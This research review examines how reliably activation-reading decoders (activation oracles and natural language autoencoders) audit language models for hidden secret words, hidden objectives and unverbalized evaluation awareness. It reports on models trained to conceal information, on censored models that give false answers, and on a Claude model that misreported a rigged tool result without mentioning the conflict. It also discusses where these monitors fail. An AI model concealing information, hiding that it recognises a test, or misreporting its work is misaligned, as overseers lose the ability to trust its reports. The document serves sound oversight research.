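Forced choice was more accurate than voting on every oracle, and on two of them it more than doubled the accuracy. Voting did worse because between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidate words. Instead, the oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and they often took the word from the question.

Torrielli and colleagues explain this by surface form competition, a term from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all possible strings, so different ways of writing the same answer compete with each other. In Holtzman and colleagues' example, GPT-3 chooses "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but it chooses "Canada" when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A.", because the unusual spelling has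 so little probability. They add that vague replies such as "I don't know" also take probability from the answers a researcher wants. The oracles' errors resemble this last case, since "secret" takes probability from "moon" without being another spelling of it.

Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 50%, "moon" 6%, and the other 19 candidates 4% between them, with the rest scattered over other words. Twenty samples will contain "moon" 1.2 times on average, and 29% of such pools will not contain it. The most common answer will almost always be "secret". If the researcher compares just the 20 candidates, "moon" receives 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. This forced choice provides no new information about the target, but it discards answers that the researcher already knows to be irrelevant.

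In 44% to 64% of cases, depending on the oracle, none of the twenty sampled answers named the secret word. In those cases, a forced choice among 20 words identified it 23% to 30% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The oracle's probabilities therefore contained information about the secret word that a vote over its written answers missed.

Forced choice does not remove competition between synonyms. If the oracle gives much of its probability to "lunar", the score for "moon" will still be too low. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that this competition can't change the chosen option if the total probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With 55% on one option and 35% on the next, the remaining 10% could not reverse their order. In the earlier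 example, 90% lies outside the list, so the competition could change which option is chosen.

A more serious limit is that the researcher has to know the candidate words. Forced choice always returns a word from the list, even for a model that hides nothing. Torrielli and colleagues consider the case without candidates or labels both the hardest and the most important for auditing, because an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what it is. Their free-text scoring also somewhat favours the oracle, because they take the first of the 20 candidate words in a sentence as its answer, which an auditor without the list could not do.

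### How common confident wrong majorities are

The most direct figure comes from Bauer and colleagues, who kept an answer on the secret-word task only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. This filter kept 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of the answers it kept were right. About 6% of these strong majorities, or 1.1% of all cases, were wrong. The filter also removed many right answers. The oracle was right in 46.6% of cases without it, but right answers that passed the filter made up only 18.3% of all cases.

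Torrielli and colleagues do not count such majorities, but their results imply that these majorities can be the normal outcome at low temperatures. On Gemma-2-9B at temperature 0.3, the vote was wrong in 78% of cases, and agreement differed from accuracy by 61 points on average. So large a gap suggests that agreement was higher than accuracy at every level. If it was, the wrong answers must account for the whole gap, because agreement on right answers cannot exceed 100%. The average agreement on wrong answers must then have been at least 0.61/0.78, which is also about 78%.

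Another experiment used a sampler that strongly favours the most probable answers, with ten runs on each case. At the sampler's sharpest setting, the ten runs tended to end on the same word, whether it was right or wrong. On Qwen3.6-27B, that word was right in 24% of cases.

The 6% that Bauer and colleagues found therefore can't be assumed to hold for another oracle or other sampling settings. Even at temperature 1, agreement ranks answers imperfectly. Counting ties as half, the wrong answer has the higher agreement in roughly 11% to 28% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, depending on the oracle.

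### "Book" and "song"

A generic wrong answer such as "secret" is easy to recognise, but one that happens to be another candidate word is harder to spot and can make the decoder look better than it is. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found this with NLAs in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used 20 secret-word versions of each of four models, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Llama-3.3-70B. For each version, they ran the same everyday prompt through the fine-tuned and original models, subtracted the original's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token, and gave the difference to the decoder. Ideally, the description then covers only what fine-tuning changed.

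They drew four descriptions of each difference and counted a success if any contained the secret word. Success was most common at tokens before the user's prompt, such as those in the system prompt. A model's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so at these positions the difference was identical for all 20 prompts. Testing 20 prompts there meant describing the same vector repeatedly, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that the success rates at these positions were mostly all or nothing.

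To check whether the successes reflected the target, they built a table with one row for each fine-tuned model and one column for each secret word. Each cell holds the percentage of differences for which at least one of the four descriptions mentions the word, pooled over token positions. The 20 cells on the diagonal pair a model with its own word, and mentions in the other 380 are false positives. The columns follow this pattern:

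| Word | Mentions for the model that hides it | Mentions for models that hide another word |
|---|---|---|
| "book" | frequent | frequent: 40% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| "song" | frequent | frequent, but less so than "book" |
| Most other words | considerably more frequent than for other models | rare |

A decoder that mentions "book" in 40% of cases regardless of the model would appear to succeed in 40% of cases on the model that hides "book", even if it detected nothing about that model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude that this tendency explains the high success rates for "book" and "song". A 40% success rate on one word in twenty adds only two percentage points to the average over all words, but it would badly mislead someone who examined only the "book" model.

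A mention in any of four descriptions counts, so the rate for a single description could be from 12%, if the four were independent, to 40%, if they always agreed.

These two words probably come from the style of the descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues report that NLA descriptions typically open with a label for the text's genre and format, such as a blog article. "Book" and "song" are natural words for such a label, and simple word matching counts them as hits. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would fit the results for activation oracles, which do not open with genre labels. None of the four oracles was right about "song" in more than 15% of cases, although three of them examined different target models.

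Genre labels caused a second error when the researchers tried to identify what three other models had learned from harmful training data, such as risky financial advice. A language model read many NLA descriptions and formed a hypothesis based on the most frequent theme. Because of the decoder's style, genre labels appeared in nearly all the descriptions, while the subject of the fine-tuning appeared in only some, so the language model treated the labels as the main finding. On a scale from 1 to 5, its hypotheses scored 2.67 on average, compared with 3.18 when an activation oracle was used.

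Further training changed which words the decoder over-reported. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the Qwen decoder for naming the right word on six of the models. On seven models kept out of training, it then named the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. Before this training, the decoder had mentioned "leaf" for all seven models, in about 5% of cases. Afterward it stopped doing so but began to mention "snow" for several models that did not hide that word, in up to 12.6% of cases. A researcher therefore has to measure false positives again after changing the decoder.

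### Dividing by negative controls

Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing descriptions of a model with descriptions of other fine-tuned models before interpreting them. For any word, the models that hide a different one serve as negative controls. One simple way to make the comparison is to divide the rate at which the word appears for the target by the rate at which it appears for the controls:

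corrected score = mention rate on the target / mention rate on the controls

Suppose an auditor collects 100 descriptions of a suspect model and 1,900 descriptions of 19 controls. The counts below are hypothetical, but the control rate for "book" is the measured 40%.

| Word | Suspect model | Controls | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "book" | 44 of 100 (44%) | 760 of 1,900 (40%) | 1.1 |
| "moon" | 12 of 100 (12%) | 19 of 1,900 (1%) | 12 |
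| "violin" | 2 of 100 (2%) | 1 of 1,900 (0.05%) | 38 |

"Book" would win a vote by a wide margin, but the decoder mentions it about as often for the suspect as for any other model. It mentions "moon" twelve times as often for the suspect as usual. "Violin" has the highest corrected score, but that score is based on only two mentions, and one more mention among the controls would halve it. The auditor should therefore require a minimum number of mentions before calculating a word's score.

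Holtzman and colleagues used the same idea for multiple-choice questions. They divided the probability of an answer after the full question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of choosing how a passage continues. They first tried dividing by the answer's probability with no context, but those estimates varied wildly, so they chose a phrase typical of the task. The equivalent for decoders is to choose controls that resemble the target, such as models fine-tuned in the same way on other words.

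Dividing by the control rate can understate a common word when it is the true answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that division gives an artificially low score to an answer that fits many questions. With a control rate of 40%, "book" could score at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, even if every description of the suspect mentioned it. A word with a control rate of 1% could reach 100. A score near 1 for "book" is therefore no evidence either way, and the auditor should not conclude from it that the model hides something else. It may help to count the single descriptions that mention a word, instead of checking whether any of four does. If the control rate for "book" then fell to 12%, its highest possible score would rise to 8.3.

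The average control rate can also hide large differences between controls. If some mention "book" in 10% of descriptions and others in 70%, a rate of 60% for the suspect is not unusual. The auditor can instead check whether the suspect's rate is higher than that of all 19 controls. If the suspect does not differ from the controls in any relevant way, its rate will still be the highest by chance for one word in twenty, so an auditor who checks 20 words should expect about one false alarm.

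All of this requires comparable controls, which an auditor who receives a single model of unknown purpose may not have. The original model is a poor substitute. In the method of Blasi Núñez and colleagues, subtracting the original from itself leaves a vector of zeros, so there is nothing to describe. If the auditor describes single activations instead, the original can serve as a control, but any change that fine-tuning generally causes will look specific to the suspect model.

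Controls that share the property being tested are no better, because dividing by them removes that property from the result. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also counted words that suggest concealment, such as "hint" and "secret". All 20 of their secret-word models conceal something, so these models cannot show how often the decoder uses such words when nothing is concealed. The researchers acknowledge having no control for these words. In one of their training runs, the words came to appear in nearly 100% of cases at almost every token position, and the researchers concluded that the decoder was describing a game of concealment regardless of its input.

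Even good controls reveal only errors the decoder also makes on them. Before the additional training, the decoder for Gemma-3-12B confused "flag" with "blue" in 6.1% of cases. If "blue" appeared in 1% of descriptions of other models, its corrected score on the "flag" model would be about 6, so the correction would make the wrong word look more credible.

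## Answers that come from the question or from the decoder's own knowledge

In the secret-word task, neither the text nor general knowledge reveals the answer. Most questions about activations lack this safeguard. If a researcher asks which country a person in a text comes from, the decoder can answer from a reconstruction of the text, from what it already associates with the person's name, or from a hint in the question. It can do the same in every sample, so pooling the samples does not remove the bias.

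### Comparing a decoder with a model that has only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two decoders report privileged information, meaning information that a reader could not work out from the input. The first decoder, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), learns to answer questions from the activations of all the input's tokens at one layer. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt designed it, and activation oracles build on their design. The second, Patchscopes, needs no training. It inserts the activation of a single token into an ordinary copy of the model at each layer in turn. Llama 3 has 32 layers, so this gives 32 answers, and Patchscopes gets credit if any of them is right.

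The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target processed a text that mentioned the country or athlete, and the decoder had to name the currency or sport. For the no-activation baseline, Li and colleagues gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model. They counted an answer as right if the correct word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

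| Model used as target and decoder | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

These are averages over the six kinds of fact. The Patchscopes figure is unstable. It rose from 38% to 49% when the researchers ran the same test one job at a time instead of in parallel, but stayed below the baseline. On Llama 3, LIT did better than the text-only model on athletes' sports (84% against 76%) and worse at matching dishes with countries (45% against 58%).

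The test cannot show whether LIT read the currency from the target's activations or recovered only the country's name and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. Either could produce the tie on Llama 3, because the decoder and the target started as copies of one model and store the same facts.

Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion was feasible by training a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from Llama 3's activations at layer 15. With the activations of all tokens, the model reproduced new texts almost perfectly, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. With only one activation, it scored at most 13 but often kept the gist. For example, it reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

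An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the original questions from the reconstructed texts. It averaged 64% with the near-perfect reconstructions, the same as LIT, and about 30% with the rough ones. A single Patchscopes answer from the same layer scored about 10%. LIT could therefore have reached its score through text inversion alone, although the experiment does not show that it did.

A decoder that works this way also carries its reconstruction errors into its answers. If it consistently recovers "Emirates Stadium" from the activation in the example, it will place the club in London instead of Texas in every sample.

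### When the target and the decoder know different facts

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on facts that the decoder had not learned. They invented 72 people and gave each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on the roughly 36,000 texts. They then gave the target the words "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the decoder about that person.

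The task has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers shuffle the facts among the names, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and facts are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

| Version | Country, LIT | Country, text only | Board game, Patchscopes | Board game, text only |
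|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 36% | 42% | 11% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 2% | 27% | 0% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The baseline, an ordinary chat model, was at a disadvantage in the original version because it often refused or wrote a long reply that did not reach the answer within 20 tokens, while LIT had learned to answer briefly. LIT scored twice as high as the baseline, and the gap was even larger on Ministral, at 100% against 3%. Someone who tested only this version would conclude that LIT reads the target's knowledge. A no-activation baseline therefore has to match the decoder's style of answering, or a difference in brevity can look like access to the target's internal state.

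Patchscopes scored 27% for board games in the shuffled version largely because it had 32 attempts and the list of well-known board games is short. When the researchers asked an ordinary Llama 3 the same question 32 times without activations, and again required only one correct answer, it scored 19% for board games. It also scored 19% for sports, compared with 24% for Patchscopes. Since most of the apparent success came from the pooling rule, researchers should pool the baseline's answers in the same way as the decoder's.

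The researchers also scored LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the original facts. LIT named the original country for 94% of people, even though the target had learned a different one. In the example above, LIT would answer "Pakistan" when the target had learned "France". More samples would strengthen the majority for "Pakistan".

Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder answered from its own knowledge. But the target also began as Llama 3, so it may still have associated the name with Pakistan, and LIT may have correctly decoded that association. The zeros in the fantasy version are also ambiguous. The target could complete a sentence about a person's country correctly 86% of the time, but it may not have retrieved the country when it processed only "My name is" and the name. In a later experiment with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier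 trained on activations from such short prompts was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

A further experiment avoids both problems. This time, the decoder learned the fantasy facts and the target never encountered the people they describe, so a decoder that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% for countries and 45% for foods. Guessing among ten equally common answers would give 10%, so the score for countries means little, but the score for foods is hard to explain by guessing, and those facts must have come from the decoder.

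LIT averaged 27% over the six questions in this experiment. When the target did know the facts, a LIT decoder trained on the same fantasy world averaged 24%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second comes from questions about people who were new to the decoder. Still, the figures provide little evidence that the target's knowledge contributed much.

Li and colleagues did not solve the problem by using a decoder from another model family, whose knowledge would differ from the target's. When they trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, accuracy on currencies fell from 79% to zero, and it was at most 20% on the other kinds of fact. In one case, the decoder gave Japan as the origin of paella. They add that their training may have been inadequate, so better decoders of this kind may be possible.

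### Tests of released activation oracles

Researchers have run similar checks on the activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3 models, mainly the 32-billion-parameter version. The tests were small, but several were designed so that an oracle could not get the answer by recovering nearby text.

In one experiment, the target had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning, and the oracle had to predict each answer before the target gave it. The oracle gave "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. Pooling the answers would have made these numbers look like a stable finding, much as "book" looked like one for the secret-word models. The researchers caution that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, but they did not check the ranking. This is plausible because forced choice recovered secret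 words that the oracles had failed to write.

A second test kept the tokens the same and varied the target's situation. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem gave all the necessary information and the other left some out. For example, one gave a swimming pool's length (25 metres) and width (10 metres), while the other gave only its floor area. From the target's reasoning about these problems, the researchers took 54 fragments that fit both situations, such as "That means we only need to". They then asked the oracle whether information was missing.

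The oracle gave the same classification for both situations in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete. Text inversion can't help here because the text is identical, so the result suggests that the oracle relied on surface cues. However, the target may not have represented the missing information at those tokens.

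The next test used moments when the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle received the activations for a few tokens, such as a full stop and "Wait", and had to explain what had gone wrong. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. About 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300, remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve by reading the preceding text.

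They then edited the earlier reasoning to give the target a different reason to stop, while leaving the tokens the oracle examined unchanged. In one example, the target originally checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed accordingly, but the words "units digit" appeared immediately before the examined tokens. Across 15 edited texts, whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. The sample is small partly because many other edits made the target continue or stop for an unrelated reason.

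On censored topics, the oracle could answer from its own knowledge. Qwen3 models contain information about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre but refuse to discuss them or give false answers. When asked what the target was hiding, the oracle could give accurate information. An ordinary Qwen model that read only the conversation did about as well, and it gave more detail on two of three topics. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations.

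The researchers suggest that training the oracle to answer questions had weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. Its statements could be true, and the target could encode the same facts, even if the oracle did not get them from the activations. Because fine-tuning changes which answers a decoder will give, a comparison with the original model is not enough, and the researcher has to test the decoder itself without activations.

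The oracle did show some signal on narrower tasks:

| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the type of change in reasoning from four options | 66% right | 47% for a model given only the same tokens |
| Predicting the previous tokens | 45% (F1 score) | 19.5% for the same kind of model |
| Predicting the next tokens | 38% (F1 score) | 29.8% for the same kind of model |
| Detecting that a user's stated preference had changed the target's answer | 0.60 separation | 0.5 for guessing |

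An F1 score combines the share of predicted tokens that are right with the share of right tokens that the oracle predicts. The first row covers only 15 questions, so the gap amounts to about three answers. The advantage on previous tokens is clearer, but the oracle was mostly trained to recover nearby tokens. When researchers added a concept to the target's activations, the oracle also detected it before the change was visible in the text.

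Vague answers also make pooling harder. In another set of 77 answers about the target's reasoning, a grading model classified 49% as vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is unsure about its calculation" fits many situations, so several samples can easily agree on it even if more detailed answers would differ.

### Why rewording the question is not enough

The wording of a question can change how often a decoder is right. Li and colleagues replaced their original question with four close paraphrases, and LIT's accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points on average, but one paraphrase cut performance on dishes and countries by as much as 60%. Accuracy fell further when they added a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect option.

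Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%. In one task, a model deliberately gives a poor answer, and the oracle has to say why. The researchers compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question supplies a motive for the oracle to accept or reject. The researchers trained these oracles with a minimal recipe on one narrow dataset, so the figure may not apply to better oracles.

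Averaging over paraphrases removes only the effects that differ between them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a target represents a user as Russian. For the wording numbered j, the decoder's score can be written as

score = v + c + wⱼ + eⱼ

where v is the score that the activation justifies, c is the effect of naming "Russian", wⱼ is the effect of the particular wording, and eⱼ is sampling noise. If wⱼ and eⱼ average out over many wordings, the mean approaches v + c. The effect c remains because every paraphrase names the same concept.

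Suppose the decoder answers yes to three such questions 66%, 70% and 74% of the time even without an activation. The average is 70%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. A hundred wordings with the same spread would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. This would give the researcher a very precise estimate of how often the decoder answers yes to questions about Russian, but it wouldn't provide any information about the target.

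Changing the concept is more useful than adding paraphrases. The researcher can ask the same question about another language and repeat both questions with a comparison activation, taken from a conversation in which the target has no reason to think of either language. These yes rates are hypothetical:

| Activation | Asked about Russian | Asked about Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| From the conversation under study | 80% | 60% |
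| From the comparison conversation | 70% | 55% |

The yes rate for Russian is 10 points higher than in the comparison, a difference that excludes the general effect of naming "Russian". But the rate for Spanish is also 5 points higher, so the decoder may answer yes more often whenever it receives this activation. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 5 points specific to Russian, far less than the original 80% suggests. This calculation assumes that the effects are additive, which is a poor assumption for rates close to 0 or 100%.

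### Do unprompted descriptions carry more weight?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a claim in an unprompted description is stronger evidence than the same claim in answer to a question. Their example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian to an English prompt. Descriptions from an NLA mentioned Russian well before the reply began. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, the oracle could have answered yes just because that was plausible.

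One way to test the argument is to compare how often a decoder reports a concept when the target represents it and when it does not. Suppose an oracle, asked whether the target represents Russian, answers yes 90% of the time when it does and 60% of the time when it does not. A yes is then 1.5 times as likely when the concept is present. If an NLA mentions Russian unprompted 30% of the time when the target represents it and 1% of the time when it does not, a mention is 30 times as likely when the concept is present. The NLA's mention is much stronger evidence than the oracle's yes, even though the NLA misses the concept in 70% of the cases where it is present.

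The advantage depends on the 1% figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support that figure for this case by counting which languages the NLA mentioned in five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The NLA often mentioned the language that the model later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The advantage is much smaller for a word that the decoder overuses, such as "book" in the secret-word experiments.

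An NLA also works from a prompt, but the user does not write it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address the decoder in this prompt as a meticulous AI researcher. They also suggested topics for the summaries that the decoder first learned from, such as genre, tone and the course of an argument, and required the last item to describe the end of the text. The decoder kept this style, so its comments on genre or on what should come next are partly a response to instructions. The user asks no question, so this influence cannot be revealed by rewording one.

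The cue can also affect how the descriptions are read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote instructions for a grading model to count references to testing, but found it difficult to make the grader distinguish descriptions that refer to a test from those that merely describe a task in a test-like format. A grader that confuses the two would make the same mistake on every description.

Their argument also applies only to claims in the decoder's output, not to omissions. With the rates above, the oracle's answer is no in 40% of cases without the concept and 10% of cases with it, so a no is four times as likely when the concept is absent. The NLA's explanation omits Russian in 99% of cases without the concept and 70% of cases with it, so an omission is only 1.4 times as likely when the concept is absent. A researcher who wants to rule out a concept may therefore learn more from a direct question,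 if its error rates are known.

### Controls for the question and the decoder

These experiments suggest several controls, each of which changes one possible source of the answer:

| Control | What an unchanged answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Give an ordinary model the input text and the question | The answer does not require the target's activations |
| Ask the decoder without an activation | The answer may come from the question or the decoder's own knowledge |
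| Swap in an activation from a different situation with the same text | The decoder is not detecting the difference between the situations |
| Reverse the order of the options | The order did not determine the answer |
| Ask a question that presupposes the opposite | The decoder is not simply following the presupposition |

A researcher who swaps the activation needs a reason to expect a different answer. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the decoder would respond differently. If the decoder gives the target's answer when it receives the target's activation, and its own answer otherwise, text inversion and shared knowledge can't explain the change.

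In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) combined two of the other controls. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign shows for each prompt whether the model recognised a test, although it mostly follows cues such as a multiple-choice format. Before the sign appeared, they asked an activation oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

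They asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. Let s be the support for "evaluation" that comes from the activation, and p the oracle's preference for the option named first. The oracle's score for "evaluation" is s + p when that option comes first and s − p when it comes second. The average of the two scores is s, and half their difference is p. Repeating the question in only one order would not separate s from p.

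A constant preference for the first option can change the answer when the researcher picks the higher-scoring option. It does not affect the ranking of cases, because it adds the same amount to every score. Donnelly and colleagues measured only ranking, by how well the scores separated cases with the sign from cases without it (0.5 for guessing). Their best result, a median of 0.632 across four datasets, used only one order, with "deployment" named first.

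For a baseline, the researchers switched off the weights that turn Qwen into an oracle but still inserted the activation. With the same question and layer, the median fell to 0.362. This comparison favored the oracle, because they had chosen its best result from 18 combinations of question, order and layer. When they also chose the best combination for the baseline, its median reached 0.580, and they concluded that the oracle added at most a little information.

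Even this comparison may make the oracle look better than it is. The baseline's score of 0.362 is worse than guessing, so it ranked cases in the wrong direction. Reversing its scores on all four datasets would give a median of about 0.638, slightly better than the oracle. A researcher would need labels to know that they should be reversed, but Donnelly and colleagues also used labels to choose the oracle's best question. On one dataset, the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with a score of 0.973, compared with 0.716 for the oracle.

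Opposite questions help when a decoder tends to agree with whatever it is asked. Suppose it says yes to "Does the model think this is a test?" in 80% of samples and to "Does the model think this is real use?" in 70%. If one of the two must be true and the tendency to agree raises both rates equally, the corrected support for a test is

(1 + 0.80 − 0.70) / 2 = 0.55

or 55%. A majority vote on the first question would report that the model thinks it is in a test, and a majority vote on the second would report that it does not.

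## Claims repeated across tokens in natural language autoencoders

Researchers cannot test a natural language autoencoder by reversing the question, because its decoder receives no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead advise readers to trust the themes of its descriptions more than individual claims, and to give a specific claim more weight when it appears at several tokens.

Readers need some such rule because most individual claims fail a check against the text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split descriptions from four released NLAs into single claims and had a language model compare each one with the source text. Across the four NLAs, 76% to 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. Some of these may still be true of the activation, for example if the target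 inferred something the text does not state. The descriptions as a whole were still informative. The same judging model, given only the descriptions, picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on texts like those in a language model's pretraining data, including one about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted claims from the NLA's output that the text could confirm or refute, judged whether each was true and classified its specificity. The broadest claims concerned themes, such as records of the Joseon dynasty. Others named an entity, such as the historical figure Jungjong, or gave details such as alleged quotations.

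The texts supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details, and even false claims were usually related to the text. One description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which did not appear in the text. Haiku sometimes misjudged claims, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it generally reliable.

NLA training helps explain the difference, because the reconstructor may need little more than the general subject of a text to rebuild the activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced them one at a time with false alternatives. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation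 only 28% of the time. Dingeto also trained simple classifiers on the activations. After a correction for chance, they recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many details may never have been in the activations.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA's own reconstructor as a stand-in for a reader and had it rank candidate descriptions against the real activation. It ranked the activation's own description above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was a fluent description with a single false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with chance given the standard error of 6.7 percentage points. This harder test covers only 35 cases, and Denamganaï assumes that the decoder's own description is true, which it may not be. Still,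 the contrast fits the training objective, which rewards the decoder for descriptions that lead back to their activations but not for ruling out a similar description with one wrong detail.

### What repetition adds

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted repeated claims over the last ten tokens of each text, true claims recurred more often than false ones.

Repetition does help against some errors. Lek and colleagues quote a description in which the decoder called one performer Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The text being described gives his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A reader who kept only what recurs would drop the invented names and keep the theme of a real name behind a stage name.

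A made-up claim that fits the text's theme could survive this filter. At neighbouring tokens, the target has processed almost the same text, and the same decoder writes the descriptions. If texts about Korean records generally lead the decoder to mention the best-known annals, it may mention them at all ten tokens. If the errors of the ten descriptions had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only 1.8 independent descriptions.

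Themes also recur more easily than details. "Historical text" describes every token in a passage, while an exact quotation may be relevant to only one. Since themes are also more often true, repeated claims could be truer on average even if repetition were no evidence at all. The following numbers are hypothetical:

| Kind of claim | Claims | True among those that recur | True among those that do not |
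|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | 100 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Details | 200 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| All | 300 | 56 of 120 (47%) | 44 of 180 (24%) |

In this example, 56% of the true claims recur and only 32% of the false ones do, yet a repeated detail is no more likely to be true than one that appears once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how truth varies with specificity and how often true and false claims recur, but not whether repeated details are true more often than unrepeated ones. Their advice about specific claims depends on that comparison. They could make it without generating new descriptions, because they labelled claims for truth, specificity and recurrence.

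Even if repetition is evidence that a detail is true, the evidence may be too weak to make the detail trustworthy. If 20% of details are true, and true details recur twice as often as false ones, a repeated detail has a one in three chance of being true. True details would have to recur four times as often as false ones for that chance to reach one half.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that all of this evidence concerns claims about the input text. Haiku can check whether a text mentions a king, but not whether the target suspects it is being tested. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the conversation, truths about the activation, and truths about the process behind the target's output, such as its plans. Auditors can check only the first kind without already knowing what the target represents, but they mostly care about the last.

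Claims about reasoning may also be true at only one token. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception at the token where Opus misreported the result, but not at earlier tokens. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A reader who discarded every claim that wasn't repeated across tokens would have lost this evidence.

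### Flagging a transcript on one description in fifty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for evaluation awareness, meaning that the target represents its situation as a test. They flag a transcript if the descriptions of 50 random tokens include even one reference to testing, so the claim does not need to be repeated.

To estimate how often this happens outside tests, the researchers applied the rule to 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two (4%), a rate they treat as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the target never wrote that it was being tested. However, two cases out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% is not clearly above the floor.

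Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the decoder was right about the subject, but this did not mean the target thought it was being tested. The same confusion arises more often with benchmark questions than with ordinary coding. The grader counted "a complex GPQA-style question" as evidence of awareness (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions), but did not count a reference to an Indian chemistry exam. It also counted a description that labeled the text's genre as a language model benchmark. The false mentions of "book" and "song" suggest that NLA decoders tend to label genre, so such a phrase may describe the text's format rather than any suspicion by the target.

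A closer control for benchmarks would be exam questions that real users want help with. For safety evaluations, the researchers did include a comparable control, using real user conversations flagged as harmful or as attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The rates on their controls were low. They also tested whether the measure changes when they steer the target or make the prompts more realistic.

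Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them. That agreement is not enough by itself, because the rule flags a transcript if any one of its 50 descriptions is positive. If the other 3% were independent false positives, the rule would flag 78% of transcripts in which the target suspected nothing. The coding transcripts suggest that false positives are rarer, since a 4% rate over 50 independent descriptions corresponds to about 0.08% per description.

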